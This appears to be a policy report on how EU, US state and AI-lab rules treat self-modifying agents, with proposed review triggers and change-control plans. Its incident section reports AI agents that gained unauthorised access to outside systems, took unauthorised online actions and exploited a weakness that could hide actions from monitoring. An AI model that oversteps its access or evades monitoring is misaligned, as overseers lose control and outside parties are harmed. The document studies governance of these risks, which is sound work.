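The EU AI Act regulates models and systems separately. As Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), this means that when an agent runs on another company's model, the model and the agent are regulated separately. The two often have different providers. A system's *provider* is the company that develops it and puts it on the market or into service, and its *deployer* is the company that uses it. The customer in the test case is both, because it built the agent for its own use.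 The Act doesn't define "agent", but agents fit its definition of an AI system, which allows for systems that adapt after deployment.

The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include systems intended for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement, and safety components of regulated products. The provider of a high-risk system must first carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those for risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

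The network agent probably isn't high-risk. The Act lists safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Classification also depends on a system's purpose, and the agent's purpose hasn't changed, so it could become twice as good at breaking into computers and stay in the same class.

A network agent's risk class could change if it took on other kinds of work. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 extend the high-risk class to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A network agent that began sorting job applications as part of a larger assignment might then count as high-risk.

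Suppose instead that the customer's agent screens job applicants. Its owner runs the cyber-security test as a safety check. Article 3(23) now matters because recruitment is a high-risk use.

A *substantial modification* is a change to a system already on the market or in use that meets two conditions. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the law treats the changed system as a new one, which needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), this duty applies without a new release, even if the current deployer just keeps using the changed system.

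Self-written tools could easily meet this test. CERRE lists external tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts among the changes that can alter a system's risks, and its example is a system that gains functions for using outside tools and acting more autonomously. The network scanner seems to be a clear case because it lets a recruitment system probe other computers, which matters for both cyber-security and human oversight.

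A new assessment may be less work than it sounds. Providers of recruitment systems carry it out themselves, without an outside body. EU guidance on product rules, which CERRE applies by analogy, also lets a company skip tests on anything the modification didn't affect.

### Changes the provider planned

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it in the original conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, one of the Act's explanatory notes, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording doesn't mention weights, so this exception could plausibly cover an agent that learns by writing tools.

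For the recruitment agent, the provider might have written a plan that lets the agent create tools, without network access, for reading and sorting applications. Under the plan, the provider would also check the agent's accuracy for men and women every week. A tool that reads a new file format would then be a planned change, but the network scanner would not. Akhtyamov's fixed list of permitted edits is another way to write such a plan.

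Providers have a reason to plan broadly. CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice because it determines who has to reassess what later. But a plan that said only "the agent may improve itself" would be too vague to assess.

Some ordinary changes are hard to classify even when people make them. In a hypothetical example from CERRE, a retailer's HR department retrains its screening system on the past year's applications or adjusts the scoring weights on the vendor's settings page, or the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Each change can alter the system's risks, and whether it counts as substantial depends on what the first assessment anticipated.

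A planned change to one system can also make another work less well. In CERRE's hospital example, a planned update makes a system that scores patients' risk before surgery more accurate for elderly patients. A separate system on the ward uses those scores to decide when to sound an alarm. Its alarms may get worse, although nobody has changed it and neither system, considered alone, has undergone a substantial modification. Agents that pass work to one another could have the same problem whenever one of them writes a new tool.

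### When the system rules apply

None of these rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It did not change the definition of a substantial modification.

It also clarified a grace period. A provider that lawfully put a type of high-risk system on the market or into service before the relevant date can keep supplying that type without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. A "significant change to the design" after that date ends the exemption.

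An employer that starts using a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from the requirements until the agent's design changes. It is unclear whether an agent changes its own design when it writes a tool. A provider could argue that the ability to write tools was part of the original design. But if that argument always succeeded, a self-modifying agent could change without limit and keep its exemption, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that depends on an unchanged design.

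The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may also apply to an agent sold as software, because it covers products with digital elements. Most of its duties begin in December 2027, and its definition of a substantial modification closely resembles the AI Act's. CERRE describes draft guidance in which the factors for assessing a software update include whether it introduces new threat vectors, enables new attack scenarios or makes a known risk more likely. Adding a tool that opens network connections might do all three, even if the agent's owner never intends an attack.

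### Europe's rules for models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models begin with a different event. A company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of the modified version. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when

(training computation used for the modification) / (original training computation) > 1/3

For the model in the test case, the customer would have to use more than about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. It has used none, because although the agent may have used a lot of computation to write and test its tools, that didn't train the model. A modifier who doesn't know the original figure can use a third of a standard threshold instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives that threshold as 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk.

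The law firm CMS reads the one-third figure as an indicator and says the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If a system's cyber-security score doubles while the model's weights stay the same, the customer has not modified the model in the ordinary sense of the word, even though the doubling might sound like a significant change in capabilities.

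The developer's position differs because it is already the model's provider. According to Orrick, another law firm, the Commission's guidelines treat any later development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, never as a new model. So the developer doesn't take on a new set of duties when it changes its own model, but its existing duties continue throughout the model's life.

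Those duties are extensive here because the Act presumes that a model this large carries systemic risk. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice describes them in the most detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

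The chapter applies to models, not systems, but its signatories accept that a risk assessment should include the foreseeable system architecture, other software around the model, and the computing resources available when the model runs. The model's assessment should therefore cover the scaffold, at least as far as the developer could have foreseen it.

Several of the Code's provisions are relevant to the test case:

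- *Evaluation points.* Signatories run lighter evaluations at points they choose themselves and define in their safety frameworks. The Code's examples of what can define such a point include elapsed time, training computation, user access, computation at inference, and *affordances*, which means what the model is able to act on.
- *Updates to the model report.* A signatory has to explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, it must update the report. Access to additional tools is one of the listed examples, along with further training, more computation at inference, and changes in how AI systems use the model.
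- *Regular intervals.* For its most capable models on the market, a signatory also updates the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is about to arrive.
- *Forecasts.* For the levels of risk it has defined, a signatory estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to state its assumptions.

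Updating a model's report can take a lot of work. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers complete a full assessment of systemic risk before they put a model on the market, and again before they update its report.

The developer's agent probably triggers this duty. Cyber-attack is one of the risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess, the developer knows about the new score, and new tools are a listed reason to update. Whether the increase also undermines the earlier explanation depends on the developer's previous tests. If it had already tested the model in a scaffold that solved 65 tasks, it learns little from a rise from 30 to 60, but if its best previous result was 35, it needs to re-examine its case for calling the risk acceptable.

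Using the agent only internally is unlikely to exempt the developer. Recital 97 exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but CERRE notes that the exemption doesn't extend to models with systemic risk.

The developer has the same duty for the customer's agent, but it needs grounds to believe that something has changed, and a single customer's test result may never reach it. The six-month update is more dependable because it comes due even if no one warns the developer, but it will reveal the new tools only if the developer looks at how customers use the model.

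The forecasting provision concerns the date of a future *model*, so a signatory could satisfy it with a trend line through model releases and still miss a scaffold that takes an existing model to the next level earlier than forecast.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The customer in the test case has not trained any model, so the law requires nothing of it, regardless of what its agent can do.

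When the developer deploys a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. The statute doesn't specify how much modification is substantial. Each large developer must explain in its own published framework how it decides, so one company could treat a new scaffold as a substantial modification and another could not.

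SB 53's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" supports a broad reading. It describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This is close to the EU's definition of an AI *system*, so a lawyer could argue that a new scaffold modifies the model. But the narrow reading seems more natural, because the law identifies frontier models by the computation used in training, and tools add none. Both readings give the same result for the developer's agent, because deployment means making a model available to a third party, which the developer has not done.

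Internal use has a separate timetable, which fits the developer's agent much better because it doesn't depend on a model being trained or released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it has set out in writing, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. This covers only assessments the developer has made, so a developer that doesn't reassess its agent after the agent writes new tools has nothing new to summarise. The developer's framework must also describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

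The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists a cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight as one way this could happen, so a doubled score is relevant evidence, but 60 solved tasks don't by themselves show a risk on that scale.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, and the answers for the test case are much the same. The clearest difference is that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and normally within 15 days in California. Better test results are not an incident in either state. If the agent used its scanner to break into another company's network, the developer would have to assess the harm separately.

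Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits, which happen even without a new release and involve someone other than the developer. In the test case, an auditor who compares the agent's current scaffold with last year's will find twelve new tools, but one who only checks that the company followed its written procedures may not. Annual audits are also slow to catch changes. The agent doubled its score in three months, so the next audit could be nine months away.

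### Company policies

Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes and risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The developer can use the same document in Europe. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft for a hypothetical developer, combines material from the EU Code, SB 53 and existing company policies, and includes sections on monitoring after release and updating model reports.

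OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to describing the test case. Version 2, from April 2025, covers any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally. It also covers major changes to how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as new features that make earlier safety reports out of date. Its highest cybersecurity level refers to a "tool-augmented model", so a capability that comes from tools counts. But an agent that is only catching up with a better one doesn't advance the frontier. If OpenAI already had an agent that solved 70 of the 100 tasks, another that rose from 30 to 60 might not qualify.

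Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on regular testing. Under version 3, from September 2025, the company gives models suitable scaffolding during evaluations so that the results reflect systems people are likely to build. It sets alert thresholds low enough to leave a safety margin before the next round of tests. It reassesses later versions of a model that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The framework also covers large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. In the test case, the framework's protection comes mainly from the safety margin, because the agent's new tools don't create a new version of the model to reassess. The earlier tests still hold if the margin allowed for a doubling; otherwise, the problem may go unnoticed until the next round.

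Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a trigger designed for this kind of change. The first version, from 2023, required new evaluations after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better training methods, and also every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The second version, from October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the interval, requiring a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had built up. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

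Twelve new tools would not have increased effective compute. The agent took three months to double its score, so a test would have been due in June under the first version's timetable and in September under the second's, whether or not anyone had noticed the improvement.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. The policy still sets a regular schedule, but for reports on the company's models in general instead of tests on a particular one.

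| Policy | Does it count scaffolds? | Does elapsed time start a review? | Does it cover internal agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Yes, for agentic systems that advance the frontier | No fixed interval | Yes, if significant |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Yes, during testing | Regular tests, but no fixed interval | Large-scale internal use for AI research |
| Anthropic, version 2 (replaced) | Yes, as months of elicitation progress | Yes, six months | Through tests of the model |
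| Anthropic, version 3.0 | As part of the overall risk | Yes, a report every three to six months | Some internally used models |

These policies bind only the companies that wrote them, not their customers. A company can change its policy at any time, so an overseer needs to check which version is in force.

### The case under each rule

| Rule | What starts the duty | Who bears it | The customer's agent | The developer's agent |
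|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | The system's provider, or whoever makes the change | No for network maintenance; probably yes for recruitment | The same |
| EU guidelines, modified models | A modification with over a third of the original training computation | The modifier | No | No, since the developer is already the provider |
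| EU Code, report update | Grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk no longer holds | The model's provider | Only if the developer finds out | Probably |
| EU Code, regular update | Six months | The model's provider | At the next update | At the next update |
| California, transparency report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The model's developer | Probably not | No |
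| California, internal use | Three months, or another agreed schedule | A large developer | No | Yes, if the developer has assessed the risk |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much as in California | A large developer | Probably not | Much as in California |
| Illinois | An annual audit | The audited developer | Only if the audit covers customers' use | At the next audit, if it covers the agent |
| OpenAI's policy | An agent that substantially advances the frontier | OpenAI | No | Depends on its best existing agent |
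| Google DeepMind's policy | Regular tests, or a materially better version | Google DeepMind | Only through its tests of the model | At the next tests |
| Anthropic's policy | A report every three to six months | Anthropic | As part of the overall risk | At the next report |

A duty that applies on a fixed schedule covers this case more reliably than one triggered by a modification or a deployment. The customer has no duty in any row unless its agent does high-risk work.

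### When does run-time adaptation become a modification?

The AI Act's exception for planned changes can be read strictly, so that the provider has to determine the changes themselves and not just give the system the ability to change. This fits the text better than a generous reading, under which a provider that builds an agent to write tools has planned every tool it will ever write. Article 43(4) refers to changes "to the high-risk AI system and its performance", and a provider can't describe a change in performance without giving some limits. CERRE similarly says that learning from use may fall within the exception, but has to stay inside the limits of the original risk assessment.

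Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. No court has tested this interpretation. The reasoning is sound up to a point, because a provider that can't tell what has changed can't show that it planned the change, but the problem is less serious for an agent with complete version records. They also report that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance on behaviour that changes at run time. In June, CERRE was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification.

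If each of the twelve tools adds 2.5 points to the agent's score, a provider that compares each version only with the previous one might never find a substantial modification, even though the total gain is 30 points. CERRE proposes that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has become substantial as a whole. It also warns against reading "substantial" so broadly that companies stop improving their products. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, which are among the members that gave support or input to the paper's series, would all benefit from a narrow reading. The concern is still reasonable, because a recruitment agent that writes a tool every day can't go through a new conformity assessment every day.

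Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, asks when an updated system is still the same system. He answers that it must keep the same function, the same requirements for working properly (such as accuracy, fairness and security), and the same level of performance against them. He applies this test to a hospital triage system that its provider retrains every night for a month. The provider also adds new fairness rules and a new way of explaining the system's decisions. The provider insists it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, while many of the clinicians want a new assessment. By Ferrario's test, the clinicians are right unless the provider had set out those changes in advance.

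For the recruitment agent, the test depends on the effects of new tools rather than their number. Adding twelve tools would not make it a new system if its accuracy, fairness and security stayed the same, but adding a single network scanner could. Applied literally, the test is too strict, because even a small improvement changes the level of performance, so a regulator would need to add a tolerance for small changes.

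Ferrario also finds no test in the Act for whether two copies of a system are the same at a given moment. This gap matters more for agents that learn during use. In his example, a triage provider has licensed its system to twelve institutions. If each copy wrote its own tools, an assessment of one might no longer describe the other eleven, and the Act gives no clear way to decide when that has happened.

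It is also unclear what counts as a test. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Developers may test high-risk systems in those conditions under rules that require a plan, registration and the consent of the people involved. CERRE notes that developers already blur the line between testing and use when they try new versions on some of their users. An agent that tries out a new tool on a live job application blurs it further, because it tests a modification and puts it to use in a single step.

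### Is the model's provider or the system's provider responsible?

In the test case, the customer knows that its agent has improved but has no duty to tell anyone, so the developer, which has duties for the model, may not find out. The Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider, according to CERRE, and a provider that serves many customers through an online interface may find it impossible to monitor what they all build.

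The argument for holding the system's provider responsible is that it controls the scaffold, so it can read the tools, restrict the agent's permissions and restore an earlier version. The model's developer can't do any of this for a customer's agent, though it can cut off access to the model. The argument for holding the developer responsible is that it knows the model best, can afford serious cyber-security tests, and can warn every customer at once if one agent reveals a dangerous capability. It can also see some of what customers do, because each request to the model includes the agent's prompt and usually its list of tools. But reading prompts to monitor customers raises privacy and trade-secret problems, and the list may omit a tool that the agent runs from the command line.

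The Act divides compliance work between vendor and customer only for high-risk systems. Under Article 25, a customer that substantially modifies a vendor's recruitment system becomes the provider, and the vendor has to give it the information and technical access it needs. A vendor whose system isn't high-risk can avoid that duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn it into a high-risk one. However, CERRE points out that another paragraph of Article 25 requires component suppliers to cooperate and has no such opt-out, so the effect of the vendor's statement is uncertain.

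These rules are all written for changes that a company makes. When the agent writes the tool, the vendor can say the change happened on the customer's premises and under the customer's instructions, and the customer can say it only used the product as sold. CERRE sees the same problem where an agent moves into a high-risk activity that nobody assigned to it, and considers the current article poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. Until the Commission or a court settles this, the vendor and customer can at least agree by contract who reviews the agent's edits and who must report them to whom, though the contract can't remove a duty that the Act imposes.

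The answer also affects which authority supervises the agent. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, the AI Office alone generally supervises a system if the same corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most other systems. Normally, then, the AI Office would oversee the developer's agent and a national authority would oversee the customer's, even though both agents run on the same model and may have written the same tools.

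## Set review triggers that do not wait for a release

In the test case, the customer's agent doubled its cyber-security score, and this created no legal duty for the customer. The customer can still test the agent, but someone must decide in advance what will prompt a test. A *trigger* is an event or measurement that requires someone to test, report, review or stop. An agent that edits itself may never have a release, so its overseer needs other triggers.

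### Why testing the model leaves a gap

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use *model-level governance* to mean safety measures based on what a particular model can do. Most of these measures come before release. They can fail if the developer misses a capability that other people later bring out, if the developer finds a capability but cannot make it safe, or if the harm from a missed capability grows. The paper concentrates on missed capabilities.

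Its main argument is that a scaffold is cheap compared with a training run, and that anyone can copy a scaffold once its design is public. Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Many outside groups have also built systems that help find such flaws.

Extra computation also narrows the gap between leading models and smaller ones. Goemans and colleagues cite a small open model, Qwen3-4B, that matched a version of OpenAI's o3-mini by using more computation on each answer. Safeguards on a closed model protect less if an open model can do the same tasks.

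They would keep model-level governance and improve it. Developers could watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites, for example, and retest a released model when someone finds a better way to use it. They would also add measures at four other levels:

| Level | Proposal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Companies whose products can do much more than the base model run their own safety tests | Finding those companies among a huge number of others |
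| Organisations | Internal rules, such as a review before anyone deploys a scaffold with unexpected capabilities | The rules can turn into box-ticking |
| Agents | Limits on access, an identifier for each agent, and tests of agents working together | Tests of groups of agents need to improve first |
| Cloud providers | Identity checks on customers, and automated monitoring for signs of misuse | Privacy, cost and coordination between providers |

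They think several weak signals might be useful in combination at the cloud level. For example, a warning about dangerous content and a sudden jump in computation could together justify opening a few specific logs, unless the activity fits the known business of a verified customer.

Critics may object that all this is premature or infeasible, and that it would spread scarce resources across a patchwork of rules. Goemans and colleagues accept that some of the proposals can't be put into practice yet. They reply that preparation takes time, so waiting until model-level governance has clearly failed would leave nothing ready to replace it. (They also answer the claim that the base model limits what any scaffold can add. Even if it does, more people become able to reach dangerous capabilities below that limit.)

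The objection is strongest against cloud monitoring, where nobody has yet studied the legal and commercial problems in depth. It is much weaker against measures for systems and organisations, because an operator can already save versions, limit permissions and repeat tests without a new law. But the paper is mostly about who should act, and an operator also needs to know when to act.

### Six possible triggers

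| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Slow changes, including ones nobody noticed | Sudden changes between dates | Tests when nothing has changed |
| Measured capability change | Gains from any cause, including a silent model update | Skills outside the tests, and lost safety at the same score | Repeated test runs |
| Accumulated scaffold change | Large rewrites, even if scores stay the same | A short edit with a large effect | Many false alarms |
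| New tools or permissions | New access, before the agent uses it | New uses of old tools | Delays to ordinary work |
| Incident | Failures that no test anticipated | Harm that nobody notices or reports | The harm itself, then a stoppage |
| Departure from an approved plan | Changes outside agreed limits | Harm from changes inside them | Writing and reviewing the plan |

A fixed calendar is the hardest review trigger to dispute because nobody has to judge whether a change was important. But an agent can become unsafe between scheduled reviews. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent behaved safely for 60 rounds of work, then suddenly began behaving unsafely. An operator can reduce this problem by testing the agent every month or every 500 tasks, whichever comes first.

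A capability trigger starts a review when an agent gains an ability that people worry about, but it works only if someone tests for that ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for them. A capability trigger therefore needs to be backed by tests on a fixed schedule.

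The number of lines changed in a scaffold is easy to count from saved versions, but it is a poor guide to the effect of the change. Every revision in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment added or removed at least 84 lines, so a 50-line limit would have sent all of them for review. Yet the held-out score moved by five points or more in only 12 of the 27 lineages, rising in nine and falling in three. A high line count is a better reason to run a quick test than to stop the agent.

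A permission trigger can work before any harm occurs, but its wording matters. A rule that requires review for "any new tool" would interrupt the network agent twelve times, mostly for harmless programs. Changing the wording to "any access to a new network, account or kind of data" could still prompt a review of the scanner without flagging most of the other tools. The rule also has to cover access the agent gains without writing a tool, because an agent with a command line can already do much of what a new tool would do.

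Some triggers should lead only to a short test, followed by a full evaluation if the test finds a large change. After an incident or an attempt to get around a permission, the agent should be stopped before the evaluation starts, because the agent may do more harm while it is being evaluated.

### Incidents interrupted training in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its own work after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each job before letting it restart. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training through rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

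The incident contributed to the August announcement, and so did OpenAI's early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber-security in the company's own safety policy. Neither the incident nor this finding depended on a release.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for all these tests.

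Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. OODA Loop reported that most of this training had restarted by the time of the announcement, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, called Anthropic the second of the leading AI labs to disclose such a pause.

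OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Pausing internal use was important because an agent with fixed weights improves through use, even when training has stopped.

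These cases are good evidence that release dates alone are a poor schedule for safety reviews. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The cases are weaker evidence about self-editing agents, because the companies' explanations concern test environments, internet access and the models' behaviour, not scaffolds that agents had rewritten.

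An incident shouldn't be the only trigger for a review, because the damage comes first and a company under pressure then has to decide for itself when to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An incident rule therefore needs a restart condition that is written beforehand and that an outsider can check.

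OpenAI's new monitoring system includes a more immediate trigger. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used by the work it monitors.

### Choose a threshold for measured change

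Suppose an operator decides that a gain of five points on a benchmark should prompt a full evaluation. If the scores are noisy, an agent that hasn't changed will sometimes appear to gain that much. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of the same version. If the operator runs the old and new versions n times each and compares their averages, the standard deviation of the difference is

σ_diff = σ × √(2/n)

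The chance that an unchanged agent appears to gain at least T points is

P(false alarm) = 1 − Φ(T / σ_diff)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution (a bell curve) below z. With Lehmann and Vahdati's σ of 3.99 points and one run of each version, the chance of a false alarm at a five-point threshold is about 19%. With ten runs of each, σ_diff falls to 1.78 and the chance to about 0.3%.

The table also shows how often the rule would catch a real gain. The costs assume 20 games per run at $10.30 per game, the average for the original scaffolds in that study.

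| Runs of each version | False alarms | Real 5-point gains caught | Real 8-point gains caught | Cost of testing the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 50% | 70% | $206 |
| 3 | 6% | 50% | 82% | $618 |
| 5 | 2% | 50% | 88% | $1,030 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 50% | 95% | $2,060 |

An operator that tests an unchanging agent weekly should expect about ten false alarms a year with one run per test, but only one every seven or eight years with ten runs per test.

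The column of 50s may be surprising. When the real gain equals the threshold, the measured gain is as likely to fall below it as above it, however many runs the operator pays for. To catch most five-point gains, the operator has to set the threshold below five. The number of runs needed for each version is

n = 2σ² × (z_a + z_b)² / D²

where D is the gain the operator wants to catch, and z_a and z_b depend on the acceptable rates of false alarms and misses. For a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a five-point gain, z_a = 2.33 and z_b = 1.28. This gives 17 runs of each version and a threshold of about 3.2 points.

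These figures assume that the noise follows a bell curve and is equally large in both versions. The 3.99 comes from one scaffold on one set of games, so an operator has to measure its own agent's noise before using any of the numbers.

### Compare with the last full evaluation

The rule also needs the right starting point. Suppose the agent makes five edits that each add four points. To keep the example simple, the scores here have no noise:

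| Version | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last fully evaluated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully evaluated | 40 | | |
| After edit 1 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| After edit 2 | 48 | 4 | 8, so a full evaluation follows |
| After edit 3 | 52 | 4 | 4 |
| After edit 4 | 56 | 4 | 8, so a full evaluation follows |
| After edit 5 | 60 | 4 | 4 |

The agent gains 20 points without triggering the five-point rule if the operator compares each version only with the one before. Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one instead triggers evaluations after the second and fourth edits.

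With noisy scores, the weaker rule might catch one of the edits by chance. At ten runs per version, a real gain of four points measures as five or more about 29% of the time. Ten edits worth two points each would also add up to 20 points, but each would have less than a 5% chance of triggering the rule.

Only a full evaluation, including the safety tests, should reset the starting point. If a quick capability check could reset it, the operator would be back to comparing each version with the one before.

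The operator will compare each new version with the same starting score, so it should measure that score more carefully than the others. An unlucky low score would make every later version look like an improvement. With 30 runs of the starting version and five of each new one, the chance of a false alarm at a five-point threshold is about 0.5%. That is nearly as good as ten runs of each, and every later check needs half as many runs. If the test changes, for example because a website in it changes, the operator needs to rerun the saved starting version.

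### Approve a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates medical software that manufacturers keep improving after it goes on sale. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to market the software. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again each time.

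The FDA proposed the idea for AI devices in 2019, and Congress added such plans to the law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* specifies what will change and how the changed device should perform.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results a change must achieve before anyone uses it. It covers data, retraining, performance tests and update procedures.
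- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The plan is for changes that would otherwise need a new application. Manufacturers can make smaller changes without one but must still document them. The guidance covers changes that need a person's approval and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". The FDA published the current edition in August 2025.

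*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) says that a manufacturer's plan for later changes should contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and should identify which ones are automatic. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application. The FDA can also require the manufacturer to notify it if a device doesn't work as intended under the plan, which in effect adds an incident trigger.

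The law also prevents one kind of gradual drift. Some manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes later made under the plan. Comparing an agent with its last fully evaluated version follows the same principle.

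A plan for the customer's network agent might look like this:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The agent may write and automatically adopt tools that read logs and settings on 40 named machines. It may not open new network connections or change its own permissions. |
| Modification protocol | Each day's new tools must pass 300 safety tests without a failure. The operator also compares the agent with the last fully evaluated version once a week, and a gain of five points leads to a full evaluation. |
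| Impact assessment | Logs may contain passwords, so a filter removes them before the agent can read the logs. The operator tests the filter every month. |

The network scanner would again fall outside the plan and have to wait for a person to review it. The plan also protects against tools that look harmless but together make the agent much stronger, because the weekly test doesn't depend on what any one tool does.

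The precedent only partly applies to general-purpose agents. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, and most of these agents have no equivalent reviewer. A medical device also has a defined use, such as checking images of skin lesions, so the manufacturer can collect cases with known answers. The guidance recommends test data that the AI never saw in training, usually from different sites. An operator would struggle to collect a representative test set for an agent that may do almost any office job.

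Most of the plans that the FDA has reviewed are for machine-learning devices, and much of the guidance is about retraining the model. An agent that writes new programs can change in many more ways. Its operator can't list every future tool, so the plan has to limit what the tools may access and what effects they may have. If the operator can't state those limits clearly enough to test them, the agent isn't ready to approve its own changes.

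### Regulate the organisation

All of these triggers depend on someone having a duty to act. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should place that duty on the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, not on particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on defined AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

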